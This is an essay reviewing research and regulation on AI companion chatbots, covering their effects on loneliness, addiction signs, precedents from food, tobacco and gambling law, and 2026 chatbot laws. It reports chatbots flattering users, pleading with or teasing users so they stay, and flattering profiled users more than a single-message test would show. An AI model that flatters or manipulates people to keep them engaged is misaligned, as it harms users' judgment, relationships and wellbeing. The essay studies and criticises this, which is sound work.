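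These results are compatible, because a conversation can relieve someone's loneliness for an hour without changing how lonely they are two weeks later. Li thinks the chatbot fell short because users had no chance to give anything back. Smith and colleagues make the related point that making sacrifices for a partner can improve a relationship. A simpler explanation is that the students gained an acquaintance at their own university whom they could meet in person.

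Chatbots came closest to rivalling human company in a study of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that experiment, users were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a sycophantic chatbot as to close friends and family, even though they had used it for only three weeks.

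Chatbots can match a human stranger for 15 minutes, and can do better than one if the user does not know which is which. None of these experiments found that, over several weeks, people responded more strongly to a chatbot they knew was an AI than to a comparable person.

### Whether more exaggeration brings a stronger response

People respond more to warmer chatbots over part of the range of warmth. De Freitas and colleagues tested three versions of their chatbot. A useless version had no effect on loneliness, one that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one that was helpful, friendly and upbeat had the biggest effect.

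People also tended to prefer chatbots that flattered them. In two experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that was not. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel and a chatbot's reply to it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of conversation. In both, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between styles of response, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

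Exaggerating a chatbot's social cues doesn't always have an effect. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT daily, by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. OpenAI reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

The trials by Kirk and colleagues tested five strengths of warmth, so their dose-response curves are more informative than any comparison of two versions. People preferred the +0.5 version. If a warmer chatbot always drew a stronger response, they should have liked the +1 version best and become most attached to it. Kirk and colleagues note that addictive drugs generally behave differently, since larger doses tend to produce more dependence.

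A peak is still compatible with a supernormal stimulus, as it was with the thickness of the gull chicks' rod, provided it lies beyond the natural signal. The trials don't show whether it does, because nobody has placed human beings on the same scale. The chatbot that people liked best was warmer than a good friend if the friend would score +0.2, but cooler if the friend would score +0.7. In the second case, people may have wanted something less intense from a machine.

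A developer who tested all five versions on users would choose +0.5, where ratings peaked, much as a drinks company stops adding sugar at the bliss point. In this trial, that version also produced the most attachment and the greatest interest in future AI companionship, so a company could reach it by following user ratings, without trying to make anyone dependent. Recent models have been moving towards this level. It is reassuring that users' preferences would give a company no reason to go on to +1, but people may become more attached to a chatbot that seems moderate than to an effusive one.

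Two features of the design make the peak's exact position uncertain. Each person used only one strength, so the curve describes the population rather than any individual. Some people might have liked the +1 version best and others the default, and their combined ratings could produce a peak in between. The adjustment also changed several traits at once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that overt displays, such as a chatbot's claims to have lived through things, may put people off as nearly human robots sometimes do. In that case, a chatbot that became more attentive without making such claims might keep gaining appeal past +0.5.

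### Whether chatbots displace human contact

In the largest randomized test of displacement, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The sample was 12,365 people, according to the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The people who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family in person.

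Random assignment makes it likely that the daily conversations caused these changes, but it is less clear how. People talked to an AI because the researchers had asked them to, so the trial doesn't show that chatbots draw people away from company. The daily chats were also too short to leave people without time for friends. Louis Fréget suggested to Fortune that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. If so, writing about the same grievances in a diary might have a similar effect, which the trial could have tested by asking another group to keep one.

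Two other trials fit that explanation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones did. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, though less dependent on the chatbot. Everyone in both trials used a chatbot, so the differences came from what they talked about.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a smaller, 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but a trial of that size could easily fail to detect an effect that shows up among 12,000 people.

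Kirk and colleagues found that people's social health was much the same whether they used warm or cold versions of a chatbot. If exaggerated warmth drew people away from human company, the warm versions should have displaced more of it. However, the conversations lasted only minutes a day, while a heavy user might talk to a chatbot for hours.

Flattery may harm relationships even when it takes no time away from them. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had discussed their conflict with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. The effects were larger when people judged a written account of somebody else's quarrel. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which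 may partly explain these effects.

These are intentions after a single conversation, and the comparison was with a less flattering chatbot. A loyal friend who took the user's side might have had the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

Outside the experiments, the evidence is correlational, so it is weaker. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes an online survey of nearly 3,300 people in Germany. Those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday matters were often lonelier and more withdrawn than those who did not. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether using chatbots makes people lonely or whether people use them because they are already lonely.

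In the randomized trial by OpenAI and MIT, participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so the link between longer use and these outcomes is only a correlation.

Studies that follow people over time can at least show which change tends to come first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that companionship use predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but could not observe what happened to the rest.

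*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted heavier chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. This second result favours the earlier rival explanation that people turn to AI companions because they lack company. Both explanations could be true, since loneliness may lead someone to a chatbot that then does little to relieve it.

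### Signs of addiction

The liking and wanting results resemble an early stage of addiction, but none of these trials diagnosed anyone. In the 21-day trial, participants found the word games more habit-forming than the AI companion when researchers asked again four weeks later. Most people who occasionally play word games aren't addicted to them, so a habit alone is weak evidence of addiction.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of behavioural addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions and sorted them by the role the companion played, such as soulmate, coach or philosopher. They then compared the harms people described with six signs of addiction, including using something to change one's mood, feeling distress without it, and trying and failing to stop.

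AI romantic partners were most often linked with changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). But damage to daily life, such as neglected relationships or goals, was more common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). This suggests that romance is not the main danger. Someone who consults an AI coach about every decision might let it interfere with more of their life than someone who visits an AI partner in the evening.

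The posts cannot show how common any of this is, because people who write about their companion on Reddit are unlikely to be typical users. For the Character.AI community, the researchers also selected posts with many votes, which may favour dramatic stories. They inferred the signs of addiction from the posts, without examining anyone.

### Who is most at risk, and who may benefit

The average effects in these trials are mostly small, but they may not apply to the heaviest users. Someone who talks to a companion for 12 hours a day may respond differently from a trial participant who talks for ten minutes. OpenAI also found that emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group of people, and an average over all users can hide their experiences.

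The studies give some clues about who is more susceptible and when. The pattern of liking less and wanting more increased most when a warm chatbot was combined with emotional topics, which is also the condition closest to ordinary use of a companion. In the 21-day trial, people with a stronger wish for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their human relationships. In the German survey, the link with loneliness was strongest among men and young people, although it may reflect who turns to chatbots when lonely.

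The most obvious gap in these studies is teenagers. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, as did Fréget and colleagues, so their results are weak evidence of how a 14-year-old would respond.

Lonely people may also gain the most, at least briefly. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, daily conversations with the chatbot that De Freitas and colleagues built worked better for lonelier participants, but the relief was temporary. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Some might have felt better anyway, so showing that the chatbot helped requires a comparison with similar people who didn't use it.

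Others turn to AI because people have treated them badly. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments, found that the strongest defenders of AI companionship described abusive partners, exploitative friends and communities that had disappeared, and did not say they preferred machines. For them, and for an older person who sees nobody all week, the alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all. A university can pair its lonely students with each other, and the experiment with first-semester students suggests this would help them more than a chatbot.

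## How food, tobacco, gambling and social media have been regulated

Banning AI companions would deprive some users of their only regular companionship. The most useful precedents are therefore laws that left a product on sale but changed its contents, price, advertising or design. Some of these laws had large effects, while others gave companies a new way to sell equally harmful products.

### Composition: artificial trans fat

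Artificial trans fat, which forms when manufacturers add hydrogen to vegetable oil to make it more solid, raises the risk of heart disease. In 2006, New York City's health board voted to require restaurants to keep it below 0.5 g per serving. Inspectors could check this from an ingredient label or a laboratory test, and diners did not have to do anything.

City researchers found that the average purchase at fast-food chains contained 2.9 g of trans fat in 2007 and 0.5 g in 2009. Saturated fat rose by only about 0.6 g, so restaurants had not simply replaced one harmful fat with another.

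Some other counties in New York State adopted similar rules. In a 2017 paper, Eric Brandt and colleagues compared them with counties that did not. They estimated that three or more years after the rules took effect, hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes had fallen by an extra 6.2% in the counties with the rules. Counties chose whether to adopt the rules, so other local health policies may explain some of the difference.

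The rule worked partly because restaurants could substitute other oils and few diners noticed the change. It also depended on knowing which fat was worse. In the 1980s, American health campaigners had urged restaurants to stop frying in beef fat, and many switched to oils high in trans fat.

### Price: taxes on sugary drinks

In March 2016, the UK government announced a levy on soft drinks that would begin two years later. Makers would pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 g of added sugar per 100 ml, 18p a litre on drinks with 5 to 8 g, and 24p a litre above that. A company selling a drink with 10 g could avoid the levy by cutting the sugar to 4.9 g, and it had two years to find a recipe that customers would accept.

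Many companies cut the sugar in their drinks in response to the UK's soft drinks levy. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that by February 2019 only 15% of the drinks they tracked had more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, compared with the 49% expected from earlier trends. A year after the levy began, households were buying about 10% less sugar in soft drinks, although the volume of drinks they bought had not changed. A later study linked the levy to an 8% relative fall in obesity among girls aged 10 and 11, but found no such fall among boys.

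In 2014 Mexico began taxing sugary drinks at one peso a litre, however much sugar they contained, so a company that halved the sugar in a drink still paid the same tax. The rate has since risen to about three pesos. Purchases of taxed drinks fell by about 5.5% in the first year and 9.7% in the second, relative to earlier trends. The tax relied on shoppers responding to a higher price, whereas most of the effect in Britain came from manufacturers cutting sugar.

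Companies also respond to the exact level of a threshold. Many British drinks ended up with just under 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, the level at which the soft drinks levy starts, and in November 2025 the government announced that it would lower the threshold to 4.5 g from 2028.

### Information: Chile's warning labels

In June 2016, Chile began requiring black octagonal labels on packaged products that exceed limits for calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat. A product carries one label for each limit it exceeds.

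Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues compared household purchases over the next 18 months with earlier trends. Calories from products that exceeded the limits fell by about 24%, but total calories fell by only 3.5%, because households bought more of other products. Some manufacturers also changed their recipes to avoid a label, and the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44%.

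The same law restricted advertising to children and removed labelled products from schools, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the labels. They still suggest that a label can both discourage shoppers from buying a product and embarrass its manufacturer into changing it for everyone, including shoppers who never read labels.

### Marketing to children

Chile at first banned advertisements for these products only if they were aimed at children under 14 or appeared in programmes with many young viewers. Preschool children's exposure to such advertisements on television fell by 44%. In 2018, Chile also banned showing any advertisements for these products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. By 2019, children's exposure was nearly three-quarters lower than before the law. Regulators can check the time of a broadcast much more easily than they can decide whether a cartoon character is meant to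 appeal to children or adults.

People who see fewer food advertisements don't necessarily eat less of the advertised food. Tobacco has a longer record of regulation, but governments introduced so many measures that it is hard to separate their effects. According to slides from the Milbank Quarterly's *The Engineering and Regulation of Ultraprocessed Foods* (2026), two-fifths of American adults smoked in 1964, when companies could advertise cigarettes anywhere. The US banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio in 1971. Higher taxes, smoke-free buildings, a large legal settlement in 1998 and a federal tobacco law in 2009 followed. Smoking has fallen greatly since the 1960s, but it still kills about 490,000 Americans a year.

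### A substitute for something people give each other

Infant formula may be the closest precedent for AI companions. Like a companion chatbot, it replaces something one person gives another, and some people cannot get the original. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted an international code on marketing breast-milk substitutes. Under the code, companies may sell formula but should not advertise it to the public, give mothers free samples, promote it in hospitals or print idealised pictures of babies on the tin.

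Free formula samples can reduce a mother's milk supply, which depends on how often her baby breastfeeds. A baby who drinks formula breastfeeds less, so the mother may produce less milk and need formula after the free tin runs out. A review of nine randomised trials with 3,730 women in North America found that those who left hospital with a formula company's gift pack were less likely to breastfeed exclusively.

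An AI companion might create a similar dependence if people who relied on it lost touch with friends or became less used to the demands of human relationships. In the large French trial, people who talked to an AI every day saw less of friends and family, which makes this plausible. But a friendship can recover after months of neglect more easily than a milk supply can, and researchers have not yet shown that a companion makes its users worse at dealing with people.

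The International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes has no legal force until a country writes it into law. By 2024, 146 of 194 countries had adopted at least part of it, but only 33 had laws that followed it closely. In a survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries that WHO and UNICEF published in 2022, 51% said formula companies had targeted them with marketing. Companies also promote milk for toddlers in packaging that resembles their infant formula.

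Even so, a code of this kind would suit AI companions better than a limit on their warmth. It could stop companies from promoting companions through schools and clinics, giving children free trials or claiming that a companion is better than a friend. These rules would not require anyone to measure a conversation, and isolated adults could still use them.

### Design: gambling machines and cigarette flavours

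A slot machine's speed, stake and odds determine how fast a player loses money. Since October 2021, spins on online slots in Great Britain have had to start at least 2.5 seconds apart, which allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. In 2025, the government also capped the stake at £5 a spin, or £2 for people under 25. If a game keeps 5% of the money staked, someone who plays at full speed with the maximum stake will lose an average of £360 an hour, or £144 if they are under 25.

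The 2021 rules also ban autoplay, which spins the reels without the player pressing anything, and "losses disguised as wins". A player who stakes £1 and gets 20p back has lost 80p, but many games used to play music and flash lights as if the player had won. Regulators can identify these false celebrations by comparing the stake with the return.

There is better evidence for limiting the stakes on gambling machines than for slowing the machines down. Louise Sharpe and colleagues tested modified machines with 779 gamblers in Sydney clubs and hotels. People played for less time and lost less money when the maximum bet was $1 instead of $10. Lengthening each spin from 3.5 to 5 seconds had no clear benefit.

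Flavours are another design feature that governments can restrict without banning the product. In 2009, the United States banned sweet, fruit and spice flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which was by far the most popular flavour. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues estimated that the ban reduced a teenager's chance of smoking by 17%. It was also associated with a 45% rise in teenagers' use of menthol cigarettes and a 34% rise in their use of cigars, which could still be flavoured.

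Canada later banned menthol as well. In a survey that followed adult smokers before and after that ban, 22% of those who had smoked menthol cigarettes quit, compared with 15% of other smokers. Exempting menthol therefore probably weakened the American law, because it gave smokers a close substitute.

### Addictive design in social media feeds

Regulators have recently applied the same approach to social media. In 2024, TikTok let users in France and Spain earn points by watching videos and exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission opened a case in April under the EU's Digital Services Act, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the scheme across the EU.

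The Commission has moved more slowly on TikTok's main product. It opened an investigation in February 2024 and two years later preliminarily found that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations made the app addictive, in breach of the Act. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, but does not ban any of these features by name. This lets regulators respond to new designs, but it leaves much more open to dispute than a limit on trans fat does.

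A 2024 California law prevents platforms from showing children an "addictive feed" unless a parent agrees. The law defines this as a feed that selects posts using information about the user. It also restricts notifications at night and during school hours. New York passed a similar law the same year.

No study has yet measured the effect of these laws on children's health. The best evidence on feeds comes from an experiment with consenting adults during the 2020 US election. When researchers replaced Facebook's ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first, people spent about a fifth less time on the site. A similar change on Instagram had a smaller effect, and some of its users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Limiting one product may move people to another, as happened with menthol.

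### When companies meet the standard and keep the harm

"Light" cigarettes are a classic example of failed regulation. From 1967, the US government measured tar with a machine that took identical puffs from every cigarette. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and lowered the machine's tar readings. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, took deeper puffs and got much of the tar anyway. In 2001, the US National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health.

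The 2009 tobacco law banned the words "light", "mild" and "low", so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. In a survey a year after the change, 92% of smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand.

Low-fat food was a different kind of failure, because the government itself encouraged companies to make a change of doubtful value. Ludwig recounts that in 1990 the US government asked manufacturers to offer at least 5,000 processed products with less fat. Manufacturers replaced the fat with starch and sugar, and used additives to imitate its texture. Full-fat yogurt usually contains only cultured milk, but fat-free yogurt may also contain thickeners, sweeteners and flavourings.

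Ludwig thinks reduced-fat products encouraged weight gain. This is disputed because many of them also had fewer calories per gram, which the inpatient trials suggest should reduce overeating. Either way, the target counted reduced-fat products, so companies could meet it without improving anyone's health.

Both failures are relevant to a standard for flattery. A regulator might test a chatbot with single messages from strangers, much as the smoking machine tested cigarettes with identical puffs. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that chatbots tend to flatter users more when they have a profile of them. A chatbot could therefore pass the test and still flatter its regular users. To avoid repeating the light-cigarette mistake, the regulator would have to test chatbots over long conversations with memory switched on.

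### Suing over a product that is hard to define

Regulators have acted on ultra-processed food before agreeing on what counts as ultra-processed. On 2 December 2025, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued ten food companies, including Coca-Cola, Kraft Heinz and Nestlé USA. Ludwig quotes the complaint as accusing them of working together "with the intent of hacking human biological instincts and processes", which is close to calling their products supernormal stimuli.

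The San Francisco City Attorney (2025) compares food companies to tobacco firms. The tobacco firm Philip Morris once owned Kraft and General Foods, and its competitor RJ Reynolds owned Nabisco. The city alleges that the tobacco firms passed on what they knew about making cigarettes addictive to the food companies they owned. It also says that a Kraft vice-president warned the heads of other food companies at a 1999 meeting that their products were damaging public health on a scale that rivalled tobacco.

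In the suit, the city alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which California law defines as something harmful to the health of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The “Food Wars” and the Courts, Part II* (2026) explains that the city therefore does not have to prove that a particular product made a particular person ill. The city wants the court to stop deceptive marketing, impose penalties and make the companies pay for measures such as public education.

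Private plaintiffs have struggled to prove that link. Brian Martinez, who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease as a teenager, sued 11 manufacturers over 179 products. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive* that a federal judge in Pennsylvania has permanently dismissed the case. Greenberg Traurig's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond* reports that Martinez had not plausibly shown which products caused the illnesses. Someone who blames an AI companion for years of loneliness could have the same difficulty, although chat logs would give an exact record of use.

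San Francisco's case has not reached that stage. The companies moved it to federal court, arguing that the real plaintiff was the city, not the state of California. Judge Jon Tigar disagreed and returned it to state court on 23 April 2026 (Foley Mansfield, *Litigation Targeting Ultra-Processed Foods*). In August, O'Brien reported that the city could not recover what it spent on that dispute (*Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*, 2026).

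Public nuisance claims can also fail. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health. But the districts were suing on their own behalf, while San Francisco is suing in the name of the state's people under a law that expressly allows it.

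Governments have proposed several definitions of ultraprocessed food. California's, signed into law in October 2025, covers products that contain certain additives and are high in saturated fat, sodium, sugar or sweeteners. The state will use it to phase some of these foods out of school meals over about a decade, as Fortune (2025) reported. The definition in the new US dietary guidelines is much broader and includes any food with "industrially manufactured chemical additives", as quoted in C&EN's *US ultraprocessed food policy accelerates with bipartisan support* (2026).

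HHS, the US health department, sent a separate federal definition of ultra-processed foods for final review in August 2026 and announced it on 2 December. The definition is for research, so it does not itself restrict any product. Beach (2026), in *Government still in planning phase for definition of ultra-processed foods*, notes that HHS described the government as only "beginning the process" of establishing a definition. Reem Ibrahim (2026), in *RFK Jr. finally defined 'ultra-processed' foods*, objects that the definition could include high-fibre cereal and sugar-free yogurt.

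Ludwig warns that a loose definition of ultra-processed food can confuse shoppers and, if written into law, could reward worse recipes. Under the Nova system, a company could use any amount of sugar, refined flour and salt without making a food ultra-processed, but might have to avoid a harmless fibre or protein concentrate. California's definition reduces this risk because it also sets limits on nutrients.

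### What carries over to chatbots

The most effective measures targeted a quantity that inspectors could check and that researchers knew to be harmful. They also changed the product for everyone, without relying on people to resist it. Some chatbot features meet some of these conditions, but few meet them all.

| Type of rule | Earlier example | Possible rule for chatbots | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
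| Composition | Grams of trans fat | A limit on warmth or flattery | No agreed test, and no known safe level of warmth |
| Price | Tax on sugar per 100 ml | Tax on minutes or messages | An hour may help one user and harm another |
| Information | Chile's octagons | Published scores for flattery | No agreed threshold for a warning |
| Marketing | Daytime advertising ban | No promotion of companions to children | Users' ages are hard to verify |
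| Design | No autoplay on slots | No unprompted messages at night | Little evidence on long-term effects |

Rules on composition and price have the weakest counterparts for AI companions because there is no agreed measure of social "dose". The ten-point scale that Kirk and colleagues used for relationship-seeking behaviour comes closest. But their trials found no detectable difference between warm and cold chatbots in users' emotional or social health, so a regulator who adopted the scale would not know where to set the limit.

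Flattery is a better candidate for a limit than warmth. Agreeing with a user's false claim or dangerous plan is clearly wrong, and current models differ widely in how often they do it. A regulator could first require companies to publish their models' scores on tests for flattery, then set a limit once the tests had proved reliable. Even without a limit, publishing the scores might embarrass the worst performers, as Chile's labels embarrassed some food manufacturers.

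Time spent on a product is easy to measure, but limiting it may not reduce heavy use. In 2019, China restricted children under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. Their data did not record players' ages, so the study could have missed a change among children. Still, teenagers can get around such limits by borrowing an adult's account, and could do the same to keep talking to a chatbot.

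Governments can act before researchers can measure everything. According to the Milbank slides, tobacco companies repeatedly demanded more evidence to delay action. Gearhardt and colleagues think food regulators can already learn from tobacco litigation, marketing restrictions and changes to where tobacco is sold. However, the evidence that cigarettes caused lung cancer was strong by 1964, whereas the average effects of AI companions in trials are mostly small and researchers disagree about their direction. That uncertainty favours rules that would do users little harm if the fears proved wrong, such as a ban on paying people to keep chatting.

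### The objection that conversation is speech

Food and tobacco laws also fit chatbots badly because a chatbot's product is conversation, and in the United States the First Amendment protects speech far more strongly than any law protects recipes. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children and rejected the argument that interactive entertainment deserves less protection. The First Amendment also limits mandatory warnings. In 2019, a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule requiring warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, partly because each warning would have covered 20% of the advertisement.

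A legal limit on warmth would raise a harder problem, because officials would be deciding how affectionately a program may speak to an adult who wants affection. Companionship, unlike smoking, is also good for people. Pataranutaporn and Mahari ask whether someone can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when the alternative is "nothing at all". But having no alternative is also a reason for caution about taking the AI away.

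The usual reply to free-speech objections is that governments can regulate a product's design and marketing without regulating its content. Ludwig makes this argument about food, writing that the First Amendment gives companies no right to advertise harmful products to children. American courts have accepted part of the argument for social media. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law on addictive feeds stand for now, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default.

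In a 2024 case about social media, the US Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, but it did not decide whether the same is true of an algorithm that gives users whatever their behaviour suggests they want. A chatbot trained on users' ratings does some of both, because its developer writes rules about what it should say and users' approval shapes the rest. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech, so American law on this point remains unsettled. European governments have more freedom to regulate, because European human rights law allows proportionate limits on expression.

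Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a cigarette. A government can ban midnight notifications whatever their content, but a companion's plea not to leave is both content and a design feature that keeps the user in the app. Consumer law offers one way to regulate such pleas. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US government claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Regulators did not need to show that Prime was addictive or that shopping was harmful. They could take the same approach to a companion that makes it hard to leave, especially since most people who stayed to argue in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues had repeated that they wanted to go.

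## Laws on companion chatbots and what they target

Twelve American states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York and California have since added second, stricter laws. China has national rules, and the European Commission has proposed a law for the EU.

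| Law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026, but SB 1119 will replace its rules for minors |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed on 10 September 2026; most duties begin on 1 July 2027 |
| New York's S9051B | Signed on 28 October 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 |
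| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative practices | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026; not yet law |

The KIDS Act still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Several bills are before the US Congress. One, the Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), would require safety by design, parental settings and independent audits.

Most people who use AI for company use a general assistant, so a law that covered only dedicated companion apps would miss them. SB 243 covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to include some general assistants. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is broader, covering nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses,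 except workplace systems and narrow tools, such as customer service bots that cannot discuss anything else.

The UK government plans to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay objects in *Intimate Functionality* (2026) that teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT, and use it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) likewise found no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship.

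### Disclosure and crisis response

All twelve states require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI. New York's 2025 law requires a reminder at least once a day and during chats that last more than three hours, according to the New York State Senate. Under SB 243, a company that knows a user is a minor must also suggest a break every three hours. Someone who talked for 12 hours without stopping would see about four of these three-hour reminders, while someone who talked for ten minutes every evening would see none.

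Disclosure helps people who have mistaken a chatbot for a person. But most users of companion apps already know they are talking to a chatbot, so they learn nothing new from a reminder.

The twelve states also require companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service. Oregon requires companies to intervene further, based on clinical best practice, if the user keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. Under SB 1119, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

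### Simulated feeling and flattery

S9051B lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer to under-18s. Some involve obvious dangers, such as promoting suicide, producing sexual material or urging a child to keep conversations secret, but others are ordinary social behaviour. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, or claim a personal or professional relationship with the user. It also may not offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or bring up the user's feelings unprompted.

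The rule against seeming human applies to fictional characters too. A chatbot probably could not play Sherlock Holmes for a 15-year-old, or Abraham Lincoln for a history project.

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. The law goes well beyond such cases, barring chatbots from having opinions or asking how a user is feeling. A good teacher does both, and a chatbot could safely be as warm if exaggerated warmth were the only problem. The law's approach makes more sense if the danger is that children will mistake chatbots for people, as turtles mistake plastic bags for jellyfish.

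Article 14 of the EU's KIDS Act is more general. It would require companies to avoid simulating personal relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

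China's rules also protect adults. They forbid AI tools to "excessively cater to users", make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*.

Both China and New York restrict flattery, but New York's law doesn't define it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group that Brinsa cites, asks whether a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would be encouraging the child or breaking the law. The ban applies "at any point" in an interaction, so a single answer might violate it, and the penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. The best model in the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues still agreed inappropriately with 0.18% of the messages designed to provoke such agreement. At that rate, a million of these messages would produce 1,800 violations if every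 inappropriate agreement counted as flattery.

A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft bill that defined a chatbot as "sycophantic" if its primary purpose was to validate a user's preferences or desires. That purpose is hard to prove when the flattery comes from training on ratings, because perhaps nobody intended it. A limit on measured flattery, like the one on trans fat in food, would not require proof of intent.

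### Appeals to stay and return

SB 1119 turns off push notifications for children by default. Several other states require reasonable measures against manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, such as points or rewards. If a social network or game includes a chatbot, the KIDS Act would stop the company from activating it automatically, displaying it prominently or encouraging minors to use it.

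New York's ban on emotional appeals probably covers a companion that says it will be lonely when a teenager leaves. But the tactic that kept people longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a teaser about one more thing the chatbot had to say, might remain legal. Such a teaser need not express any emotion, and S9051B's separate rule on engagement applies only when engagement overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails.

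An earlier New York bill would have required reasonable steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, the pattern that makes slot machines hard to leave. *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, generally opposed such bills but accepted that features resembling gambling can manipulate children. This suggests that even critics of wider regulation could support some rules on engagement.

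### Memory

A companion that remembers past conversations can seem to know the user. Article 14 would, by default, stop chatbots from using a minor's past conversations in later ones. Roeingh explains that the Commission wants to prevent chatbots from accumulating sensitive information and reinforcing harmful patterns.

If a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and writes "I've decided" the next morning, a chatbot without access to the first conversation may not detect the danger in the second. The KIDS Act therefore allows information from earlier conversations to be reused where safety requires it.

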